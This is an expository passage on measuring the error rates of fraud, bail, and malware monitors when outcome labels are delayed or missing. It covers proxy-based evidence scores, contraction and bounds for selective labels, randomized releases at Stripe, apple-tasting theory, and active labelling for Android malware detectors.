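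This weakness matters in practice. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays in advertising differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time. With a new type of fraud, nobody has yet seen how long victims take to complain. A fraud monitor's delay model would also have to distinguish payments that investigators checked from those they didn't, because the two groups get their labels at very different speeds. A fraud that the cardholder never notices stays in the data as a genuine payment, however good the delay model is.

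### Grading the evidence while labels are missing

An operator who can't yet measure the miss rate still has to decide whether to keep relying on the monitor. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports that decision. It has four parts:

- **Completeness** is the share of recent decisions with confirmed labels.
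- **Freshness** is exp(−0.02 × age), where age is the number of days since the median date of the newest labelled payments. It falls to 0.55 after 30 days.
- **Reliability** is the monitor's F1 on true labels or, when there are none, an estimate from proxy signals.
- **Representativeness** measures how closely current payments resemble the old ones.

The parts combine as follows:

**score = gate × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)**

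The gate is 1 unless completeness is below 0.6 or reliability is below a set minimum, in which case it shrinks in proportion. This way, fresh and representative data can't make up for a lack of labels or a poor model. The evidence is rated sufficient at a score of 0.8 or more, degraded from 0.5 to 0.8, and insufficient below 0.5.

Solozobov describes seven kinds of proxy signal and tests three: changes in the monitor's scores, in its inputs, and in its uncertainty. The method converts each change into a "health" value, which is 1 when nothing has changed and 0 when the change reaches a preset cap, then averages these values to estimate reliability. In the first month of the test, the health value was 0.854 for scores and 0.722 for uncertainty, which counts double, so the estimated reliability was 0.766.

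The test used 590,540 online payments from a public dataset called IEEE-CIS, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first month and followed it for five more, with labels becoming scarcer and older. Three further runs added artificial drift: noise in the inputs, noise together with wrong labels, or a change only in the labels, with more and more frauds relabelled as genuine. These are the scores in the final month:

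| Added drift | Score from proxy signals | Score from true labels | Months in which the proxies detected the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.167 | – |
| Inputs only | 0.105 | 0.121 | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and labels | 0.159 | 0.037 | 5 of 5 |
| Labels only | 0.294 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

Like any label-free signal, the proxies missed the change that affected only the labels. The proxy score was identical to its score without drift, while the score from true labels fell almost to zero. Solozobov states this limit and recommends checking true labels periodically, perhaps more often than every 30 days.

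The perfect detection rates in the middle rows overstate how useful the proxy score would be to a bank. Solozobov counts a detection when the proxy score differs by more than 0.05 from the score for the same month without the added drift, but a bank has no drift-free copy of its traffic. The alarm can also be false. In the first month of input drift, the proxy score dropped by 0.098, while the classifier's F1 barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.179.

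The grades also depend heavily on choices that the test doesn't validate. The classifier's F1 never exceeded 0.182, so its score could not have reached 0.8 even with complete, fresh and perfectly representative labels. Solozobov lowered the minimum reliability from 0.7 to 0.15 to suit this weak classifier, and set the weights for the proxy signals by judgement. Half of the weight goes to completeness and freshness, which are the same in both versions of the score, so the two versions would tend to fall together even if the proxies were useless. Solozobov acknowledges this overlap, and that the study used one dataset with artificial drift and did not test whether acting on the grades improves decisions.

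Completeness is still a useful warning in a case like the fading wave. Hardly any payments from week 6 have a confirmed label, so the gate would reduce that week's score to near zero and the operator would know not to trust the apparent decline. But this works only if the operator counts undisputed payments as unresolved. If the bank presumes them genuine straight away, completeness is 100% and the operator gets no warning.

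Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, replaces the grade with a rule about error rates. Investigators audit a random sample of payments, and the operator waits for those labels to mature. The monitor may then approve a group of payments automatically only if

**upper bound on the audited error rate + assumed drift per day × average age of the labels ≤ error limit**

With a limit of 1%, labels that are 60 days old on average and an assumed drift of 0.01 percentage points per day, the drift allowance is 0.6 percentage points, so the upper bound from the audits must be 0.4% or less.

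The operator has to choose the drift allowance in advance because it can't be determined from the data. Deng proves that, without some assumption about the labels that have not matured, the same records are compatible with a current error rate of either 0% or 100%. In tests with simulated audits on three financial datasets, the rule let the monitor handle 67% to 84% of cases automatically, but those figures were calculated assuming no drift.

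## Bail and blocked payments, where only released cases show an outcome

A payment that a bank blocks never produces an outcome, so waiting for labels to mature doesn't help. Courts have the same problem with bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a defendant who goes home can fail to appear in court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" for such data in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Researchers have since worked out how much they can learn from past bail decisions, while the payment company Stripe has described how to create the missing outcomes on purpose.

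### What judges see and the data leave out

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict that risk from age, current charges and criminal record.

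Here x stands for the facts in the data and z for anything else the judge notices, such as the defendant's manner or a gang tattoo. The algorithm uses only x, while the judge uses both. If judges use z well, a jailed defendant is riskier than a released one with the same x, and an algorithm trained on released defendants underestimates the risk of those in jail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that computer scientists' methods for selective labels tend to assume that z plays no part.

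The algorithm's AUC on released defendants was 0.707, but the usual accuracy measures like this one don't show whether it would make better decisions than judges. An algorithm with a much higher AUC could not improve on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a much weaker one could improve on judges who released people at random.

Some evidence against the judges relies only on observed outcomes. They released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged risk, or they may only be very reluctant to jail anyone.

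### Contraction: letting the algorithm jail more people

If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, the result is known, because a person in jail can't skip court. If it would release someone the judge jailed, the result is unknown. Contraction uses only the known results:

1. Find judges who hear similar defendants but release different shares of them.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released.
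3. Rank them by predicted risk and, on paper, jail the riskiest until the release rate equals that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures to appear among those still released, as a share of all the defendants the lenient judge heard.
5. Compare this with the stricter judge's failure rate, calculated in the same way.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 defendants, assigned at random.

| | Released | Jailed | Failed to appear |
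|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 30 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm jails 20 more | 70 | 30 | 9 |

Nine of the 20 people the algorithm would jail had failed to appear. Jailing those 20 would leave nine failures among the people released, compared with 12 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues divided the New York judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The algorithm would have cut failures by 20.1% by jailing the same number of extra people, or by 9.9% by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more. All of the second group's extra jailings could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Across all four stricter groups, the algorithm needed on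 average 48% as many extra jailings as the judges to achieve the same reduction. Reluctance to jail can't explain this, because the stricter judges did jail more people but often chose lower-risk ones.

The comparison fails if lenient judges hear safer defendants than strict judges do. New York doesn't formally assign cases at random, but each case goes to whichever judge is on duty. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

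Contraction also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using z. If they were unusually good at spotting dangerous people, their released defendants would be unusually safe, and the algorithm's measured performance would partly reflect the judges' skill. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the lenient judges' releases and used it to predict failures among the stricter judges' releases. If the lenient judges had been more skilled, the predictions should have been too low, but they were about right. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because strict judges who use z may also release safer groups by releasing fewer people, and the two effects could cancel out.

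Later work suggests that what judges notice often misleads them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. But the other 10% evidently did at least as well as the algorithm, and a fraud investigator may well have more useful private information than a judge at a short hearing.

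Even when its assumptions hold, contraction evaluates a combined system in which a lenient judge decides first and the algorithm then jails some of the people the judge released. An operator can use the same idea to test a stricter threshold or an additional classifier by counting how many past cleared cases it would have blocked and how many of those were harmful. The method can't test a looser threshold, because the outcomes of blocked cases are unknown.

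### Upper and lower bounds for the people nobody released

An algorithm that replaced the judges would release some people they had jailed. To estimate the effect, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each jailed defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar x. In the published version (2018), they estimate that the algorithm could reduce failures by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures.

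Those figures assume that z adds little. If judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, this method gives them the failure rate of young defendants without tattoos. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The algorithm could then still reduce failures by about 14% (58.3% of the original reduction) or jailing by about 19% (44.2% of the original reduction). Much of the benefit remains because most of it comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are in the data.

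The two-judge example shows how such bounds work. Suppose the algorithm alone decides on the lenient judge's 100 defendants and releases 70. The lenient judge had released 66 of those 70, and eight of the 66 failed to appear. The judge had jailed the other four, so their outcomes are unknown and the algorithm's total is between eight and 12 failures. The strict judge had 12 failures at the same release rate, so the algorithm does at least as well as the strict judge even if all four would have failed to appear.

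If the algorithm instead released 95 people, including eight the judge had jailed, the range would be wider. Of the other 87, 16 are known to have failed, and the outcomes of the eight are unknown, so the total would be between 16 and 24. The lenient judge had 18 failures, so the court could not tell whether failures would rise or fall. Data on more defendants would not narrow the range, because its width is the share of defendants whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would release.

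When a trial randomly assigns cases to two ways of deciding, such as judges with and without AI advice, researchers can calculate exactly how much the two differ in errors, even though many outcomes are missing. D'Amour (2025) explains this recent result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. In the example, a strict judge and a more lenient one hear similar defendants, so each group contains about the same number who would fail to appear if released. The strict judge jailed 20 more people and had six fewer failures to appear. That judge therefore jailed six more people who would have failed to appear and 14 more who would have appeared, although nobody can tell which people those 14 are.

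The trial also narrows the bounds for an algorithm that has never made a live decision. Based on the lenient judge's data, at least eight of the 70 people the algorithm would release would fail to appear. If a third judge with similar defendants released 60 people from that group who then appeared, at most ten could fail to appear, so the range shrinks from 8–12 to 8–10. D'Amour points out that this improves on Lakkaraju and colleagues' proposal to compare the algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

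Bounds can be enough to justify changing an algorithm. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test for whether the current algorithm is inefficient whatever the missing labels are. If it is, they construct an algorithm that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. They can replace the bounds with a single estimate if the recorded data explain who was selected and everyone had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume everyone had some chance, because people whom every expert would refuse never enter the labelled data.

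### Stripe's deliberate releases

An operator can observe outcomes for some blocked cases by releasing a few at random. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explains how Stripe does this for card payments. A fraud model performed well on past data, and Stripe began blocking payments that scored above 50. A model trained in the same way a year later performed much worse. Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the first model's blocking, which kept many frauds out of the second model's training data, although fraudsters also change their methods.

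In the simplest version of the remedy, 5% of the payments that the model would block go through. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each allowed payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

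The monitor's estimated precision is 80%, and its miss rate is 10,000 / 90,000 = 11%. Without the releases, Stripe would know that it had missed 10,000 frauds but not how many it had stopped. The miss rate could then be anything from 9%, if every blocked payment was fraudulent, to 100%, if none was.

This release lets through 4,000 extra frauds, 40% more than would get through without it. A much smaller release would measure the miss rate nearly as well. If 0.5% of the high-scoring payments went through, about 400 of them would be fraudulent, and the estimate would be within about 0.4 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. That calculation treats payments as independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session together.

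Stripe also varies the chance of release with the score. It releases more of the payments that score just above 50, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100. This makes better use of a limited budget for letting fraud through, which is $10,000 a month in Manapat's example. Stripe records each payment's chance of release and weights the outcome by one over that chance, as in a random audit.

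Stripe can use the same records to test other thresholds. Suppose it allowed four payments: a genuine one with a score of 10 and a weight of 1, a fraud with a score of 45 and a weight of 1, a genuine one with a score in the fifties and a weight of 4, and a fraud with a score of 65 and a weight of 5.

| Block scores above | Precision | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 / 10 = 60% | 6 / 6 = 100% |
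| 50 | 5 / 9 = 56% | 5 / 6 = 83% |
| 62 | 5 / 5 = 100% | 5 / 6 = 83% |

Stripe can evaluate any number of new models this way without running a separate live test for each. In practice, four payments are far too few, and even large samples can give unstable estimates. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window. Releasing more high-scoring payments would make the estimates more stable but let through more fraud.

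The records also reflect how fraudsters behave under the current policy, and fraudsters may behave differently under a new one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings where a published model changes the population and the operator sees outcomes only for accepted cases.

### What random loans revealed

Lenders have used random approvals to check methods that guess the missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain from the company Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. About 1,300 of these loans (66%) went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of normally accepted loans.

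Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo had accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%. The random loans must have differed in some other way, perhaps because they came from another period.

Kozodoi and colleagues used loans released at random to test ways of estimating a model's AUC. Estimates that used only accepted loans were off by about 0.12. Reweighting the accepted loans to look more like all applications did no better, with an error of 0.13. A method that also filled in rejected applicants' outcomes at random, using their existing risk scores as probabilities, had an error of only 0.01. That is impressive for a method that needs no random releases, although the researchers needed them to show that it worked.

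Retraining a model on guessed outcomes is less promising. Kozodoi and colleagues found only modest potential gains. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), a statistical study of missing outcomes in lending, cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining of this kind can raise accuracy while sharply lowering recall, the share of positive cases the model detects.

### Why a learner has to taste some bad apples

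*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) develops a theory of learning from one-sided feedback. A learner sees one apple at a time and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a payment monitor, tasting an apple means letting a payment through.

A monitor that blocks every payment it flags may never get evidence that one kind of flagged payment is harmless. Suppose it will flag 10,000 payments and release each with probability p. The releases let through at most 10,000 × p frauds. If the monitor is wrong about one kind of payment, it will block about 1/p genuine payments of that kind before a release exposes the error. Lowering p lets through fewer frauds but blocks more genuine payments. Assuming the maximum number of frauds, the total number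 of mistakes is lowest at p = 1%, with about 100 of each type and 200 in all.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the general limit that Long and colleagues proved:

**expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2 × √(T × M₋)**

T is the number of cases. If the learner saw every label, it would accept at most M₊ bad cases and reject at most M₋ good ones. In the example, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, which gives 2 × √10,000 = 200.

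Raman and colleagues show that, when one of the rules the learner is considering is always right, the number of mistakes over T cases stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T, depending on the set of rules. The √T growth does not occur when the learner sees every label, so it results from one-sided feedback.

Recent work relaxes some of the original conditions. Chase and Mehalel (2025) prove in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner doesn't have to choose at random. But a fixed rule is less useful for measurement, because weighting released cases by their chance of release can't account for cases the rule always blocks. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which case to decide next. This adds a fourth pattern, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. For some sets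 of rules, it still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, finds that when cases have no distinguishing features, the best policy is an acceptance threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate. Early on, a label can improve many later decisions, so accepting more doubtful cases to get labels is worth the risk.

### When releasing a suspected case is too dangerous

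The limit of 200 mistakes counts a released fraud and a blocked genuine payment equally. If a bad release does c times as much damage as a wrongly blocked payment, the best p in the example falls to 1 / √(10,000 × c), and the limit on total damage rises to the equivalent of 200 × √c wrongly blocked payments. Blocking everything would wrongly block at most 10,000 payments, which is the lower limit when c is above 2,500, so beyond that point the guarantee gives no reason to release anything. Few card payments are that harmful, but releasing instructions for making a biological weapon could be.

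Operators of many monitors can get labels without releasing blocked cases. A bank needs a later event to establish that a payment was fraudulent, but a reviewer can read a blocked chatbot prompt and decide whether it was harmful. Reviewing a random sample of blocked prompts is enough to estimate the monitor's precision, and it exposes no one to a harmful answer. To find what the monitor missed, reviewers still have to check a random sample of cleared traffic.

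When the text alone doesn't show whether a block was correct, the operator can replay the blocked case somewhere it can do no harm. A security team can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer, and an AI company can generate the answer to a blocked prompt without sending it to the user. The active monitoring that Piet and colleagues built for jailbreaks worked similarly. Replay shows the chatbot's answer but not what the user would have done with it.

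*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) applies a related idea to automated cryptocurrency trading. After the system rejects a trade, it keeps recording the market to see what happens next. This risks no money, but the recorded outcome can differ from what the trade would have produced, for example because a real purchase could have moved the price.

Delayed release suits cases where more evidence will arrive soon. A bank could hold a payment for a day while an investigator phones the cardholder. Stripe's system lets businesses queue medium-risk payments for manual review. Honest customers must wait, and payments that remain blocked after the review still have no outcome, so the bank must rely on the investigator's verdict.

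Sometimes only expert judgement is available. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions about what would have happened to such patients, without trying to produce a single corrected set of labels. An operator who uses expert verdicts on blocked cases could likewise record disagreements and report results under each expert's labels.

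When experts agree on a case, their verdict can stand in for the missing label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests this in simulations modelled on a child-abuse hotline, where outcomes are available only for reports that staff decide to investigate. Combining observed outcomes with consistent expert decisions gave the best results in every scenario except one designed to make the method fail. Expert agreement is most useful for cases that everyone would block, since those never produce an outcome. But experts can agree on a mistake, and a blocked case has no outcome to reveal it. An operator can partly check for this by mixing released cases with known outcomes into the cases experts review, then measuring how often their unanimous verdicts on the released cases are right.

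## Android malware and the choice of samples to label

A malware analyst can take any app apart and decide whether it is harmful, even if the detector blocked it and nobody ever ran it. App labels are scarce because analysts have limited time, not because the answer is unknowable, as it is when we ask what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand, while a large antivirus vendor can receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day.

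Most research on this problem uses active labelling. Each month, the detector picks a fixed number of new apps, analysts label them, and developers retrain the detector on the enlarged collection. The detector needs these updates because malware authors modify old families of related apps and write new ones, and harmless apps change as well.

### Testing detectors in time order

Published Android malware detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury and colleagues showed that much of this performance came from how researchers had built their tests. They retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

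| Test | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A random split puts a few members of almost every malware family into the training set, including families that first appeared near the end of the period. The detector then only has to recognise other members of those families in the test set. In real use, it has to detect new families without having been trained on any of their members.

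The last row has the right time order but far too much malware, since most estimates of malware's share of Android apps are between 6% and 19%. If 90% of apps are malicious, flagging every app gives a precision of 90%, a miss rate of zero and an F1 of 0.95, and neither detector did noticeably better. Pendlebury and colleagues also require the harmless and malicious apps to come from the same months. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising an app's age, for example from its use of Android functions that did not exist earlier.

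Under these rules, they measured how much new labels improved detection. Without updates, DREBIN's F1 averaged 0.58 over the two test years. When it also trained on the 1% of apps it was least certain about each month, 709 labels in all, the average rose to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82, so 1% of the labels brought more than half of the gain. For MaMaDroid, the same 709 labels raised the average from 0.32 to 0.46. But when the researchers removed harmless apps from its training set until half of the remaining apps were malicious, it reached 0.53 with no new labels.

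Pendlebury and colleagues did not include labels for randomly chosen apps in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from having recent labels for any apps.

### Uncertainty based on similar apps

The usual way to choose which apps to label is uncertainty sampling, which picks those whose scores are closest to the detector's threshold. It overlooks new malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tried to find such apps by also checking how well the detector's verdict on an app fits the labels of similar apps. Many later papers build on their method.

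They train an encoder, a neural network that turns each app into a list of numbers, so that the distance d between two apps follows three rules. The margin m is a constant chosen in advance.

| Pair of apps | Desired distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | As small as possible | d |
| Both harmless, or malware from different families | At most m | max(0, d − m) |
| One harmless, one malicious | At least 2m | max(0, 2m − d) |

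Training minimises the average penalties together with an ordinary classification loss. The middle rule is new. An earlier method pushed different malware families apart as hard as it pushed malware away from harmless apps. Because most apps are harmless, a new family often landed among harmless apps. In one example, about half of the apps from the admogo family landed in or near the harmless region. With the new rule, they landed among other malware, even though the encoder was not trained on any admogo apps.

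To choose apps for labelling, Chen and colleagues compute what they call a pseudo-loss:

1. Let the detector predict whether the new app is harmful.
2. Find the labelled apps closest to it.
3. Pretend that the prediction is correct, and compute the average penalties between the new app and these neighbours. (The same-family penalty drops out because the new app's family is unknown.)
4. Add the classification loss, also computed as if the prediction were correct.
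5. Send the apps with the highest totals to the analysts.

Suppose m is 1 and the detector calls an app harmless. The app is 1.2 from its harmless neighbours and 0.9 from its malicious ones, so the penalties are 0.2 and 1.1, totalling 1.3. Suppose the detector also correctly classifies a modified version of known malware that is 0.3 from its malicious neighbours. This second app has no penalty if no harmless app is near, so the analysts would label only the first.

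Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one year of apps, used the next six months to choose its settings, and then updated it monthly. The table compares their detector with a linear classifier that uses uncertainty sampling, which was the best earlier method in most of their tests.

| Apps | Labels a month | Miss rate, linear | Miss rate, Chen | False-positive rate, linear | False-positive rate, Chen |
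|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| | 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 0.68% | 0.44% |
| | 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0.86% | 0.48% |
| | 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 0.90% | 0.50% |
| 2019–2021 | 50 | 48.8% | 27.7% | 0.29% | 0.53% |
| | 100 | 43.1% | 27.4% | 0.32% | 0.41% |
| | 200 | 40.3% | 27.7% | 0.37% | 0.39% |
| | 400 | 34.7% | 21.5% | 0.43% | 0.31% |

On the older apps, a detector that received no new labels missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, ordinary uncertainty sampling reduced this to about 14%, and the new method reduced it to about 9%. The new encoder with ordinary uncertainty sampling missed 11.9%, so about half of the new method's five-point improvement came from how it chose apps to label. On the newer apps, the method's advantage was much larger, but increasing the number of labels from 50 to 200 a month did not lower its miss rate.

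Chen and colleagues report that their method needs only an eighth of the labels, because it reached an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month while the earlier methods needed 400. That factor depends heavily on the target F1. The linear classifier had already reached 88.4% with 100 labels, so for a target of 88% the table supports a saving of half but doesn't show whether the saving is larger.

The best evidence for the pseudo-loss comes from Mecor, a ransomware family. In June 2014, both detectors missed every Mecor app, and these apps made up 47% of the malware they missed. The pseudo-loss selected some Mecor apps for labeling that month, and the new detector's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none for the rest of the year, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low.

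### Starting with a fifth of the labels

Chen and colleagues assume that every app from the initial period has a label, including the name of its family if it is malicious. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only a random 20% have labels. They used the same two Android collections, plus BODMAS, a collection of 134,000 Windows programs spanning about a year.

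SEED pairs each unlabelled app with a labelled one, without needing malware family names. It compresses the encoder's output to the directions in which the labelled apps vary most, then looks for labelled apps within a small angle of the unlabelled one. From these, it picks the nearest app in whichever class is more common among them. SEED then trains the detector to classify both apps the same way. If no labelled app is close enough, it leaves the unlabelled one out.

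The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over the months after the initial period. A perfect detector would score 1.

| Collection | Method and share of early apps labelled | 50 labels a month | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Chen, 100% | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.772 |
| | Chen, 20% | 0.532 | 0.613 | 0.521 | 0.552 | 0.571 |
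| | SEED, 20% | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.810 |
| Android 2019–2021 | Chen, 100% | 0.807 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| | Chen, 20% | 0.536 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.780 | 0.847 |
| | SEED, 20% | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| Android 2012–2018 | Chen, 100% | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| | Chen, 20% | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| | SEED, 20% | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.944 |

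With fewer early labels, the older method did much worse on the Windows programs at every budget. On the newer Android apps it lost 0.27 with 50 labels a month but only 0.06 with 250, so later labels partly made up for the missing early ones. On the older Android apps it lost almost nothing and beat SEED throughout. Amalapuram and colleagues think this is because that collection describes apps by groups of functions with similar meanings, so the encoder can easily recognise related malware.

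Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little. The older method's results for 100 and 200 labels on the newer Android apps are identical in every reported digit, including the spread between runs, so one of them is probably a copying error. The large gaps on Windows don't depend on either of those results.

Giving SEED more labels each month made no consistent difference on Windows. But the labels had to come from analysts. A version that labelled the new apps itself scored only about 0.4 on the newer Android apps.

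SEED also chooses apps in nearly the opposite way from Chen and colleagues. When Amalapuram and colleagues picked the apps furthest from the labelled ones, most were harmless, because harmless apps are much more common and they drift too. The detector became biased towards "harmless" and its performance fell. They now label equal numbers of the apps closest to the labelled harmless ones and those closest to the labelled malware. These are the most typical apps of each class, although Amalapuram and colleagues still describe them as the most uncertain. Labelling typical apps works, which suggests that a balanced set of recent labels may matter as much as finding the hardest cases.

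### Does active choice beat random choice?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Amalapuram and colleagues compare their selection rule with random choice in their main tests. Alam and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, when they added 50 analyst labels a month to their self-training method. On two collections of Android apps, choosing the apps the detector was least certain about worked better than choosing at random, at least for a detector built from decision trees.

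*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) systematically compares strategies for choosing which samples to label, across types of malware and under several labelling budgets. It notes that earlier studies had shown the potential of active labelling but had not made this comparison. *CITADEL* (2025) tests a combination of active labelling and learning from unlabelled apps on a much larger scale, including one collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

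Active choice probably helps in most months, but the size of its advantage over random choice is much less certain than its advantage over not updating at all. It can do worse than random choice when a new malware family looks harmless to the detector. Suppose 5,000 apps arrive in a month and 50 belong to a new family. Labeling 200 apps at random would give an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 50. With the same budget, uncertainty sampling picked no Mecor apps for half a year.

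### Why chosen labels mislead as measurements

Suppose a detector classifies 5,000 apps in a month, 500 of them with low confidence. It is wrong about roughly 100 of these 500 and 45 of the other 4,500, so its true error rate is about 145 / 5,000 = 2.9%. If analysts label 200 of the 500 low-confidence apps, they find about 40 errors, a rate of 20%. An operator who took this as the detector's overall error rate would report about seven times the true rate.

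Inverse-probability weighting, which corrected the chatbot monitor's miss rate earlier, also works here if the operator chooses apps at random. The operator could randomly draw 180 of the 200 apps from the uncertain group and 20 from the rest. Each uncertain app then has a 180 / 500 chance of being chosen and counts 2.8 times, while any other app has a 20 / 4,500 chance and counts 225 times. On average, the analysts find 36 errors among the uncertain apps and 0.2 among the others, so the weighted total averages 100 + 45 = 145 errors, or 2.9% of all apps, which matches the true error rate.

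*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that such weights add variance. In the example, the 20 labels from the larger group contain no error in 82% of months, which gives an estimate of about 2.0%. A single error among them raises the estimate to about 6.5%. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) develops weighted estimates for apps chosen one after another, including a version with lower variance.

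An operator may not want to use the same weights for training. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that overfitting makes a model look too accurate on its training data, while choosing difficult cases makes it look too inaccurate. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one may not improve the model.

Weighting still can't account for apps that had no chance of selection. Uncertainty sampling and the pseudo-loss normally select only the highest-ranked apps, so a new family that the detector confidently classifies as harmless never gets labelled. A better ranking makes this less common, as it did with Mecor. But if the next family's nearest neighbours were harmless apps, its pseudo-loss would also be low, and the operator could not tell from the chosen labels that the family had been missed.

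A random audit would eventually find the new family, but slowly if the family is small. With 20 random labels a month, the chance of finding at least one of the family's 50 apps is about 18% in the first month. If apps from the family keep arriving at the same rate, the chance rises to about 91% within a year.

### What halving the budget costs in theory

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz studied the value of a limited number of labels in 2005. In their setting, a learner predicts n cases using advice from N experts, which here could be N candidate detectors, and may ask for only m labels. The regret, meaning the learner's extra mistakes compared with the best single expert, grows in the worst case as

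**n × √(ln N / m)**

Halving the number of labels therefore increases the regret by 41% (a factor of √2), and halving the regret takes four times as many labels. With 60,000 apps a year, ten detectors and 200 labels a month, m is 2,400 and, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1,860 extra mistakes. With 100 labels a month, it gives about 2,630.

Chen and colleagues' miss rates on the older apps rose by between 11% and 45% with each halving of the budget. This isn't a test of the theorem, because a miss rate includes mistakes that even the best detector would make.

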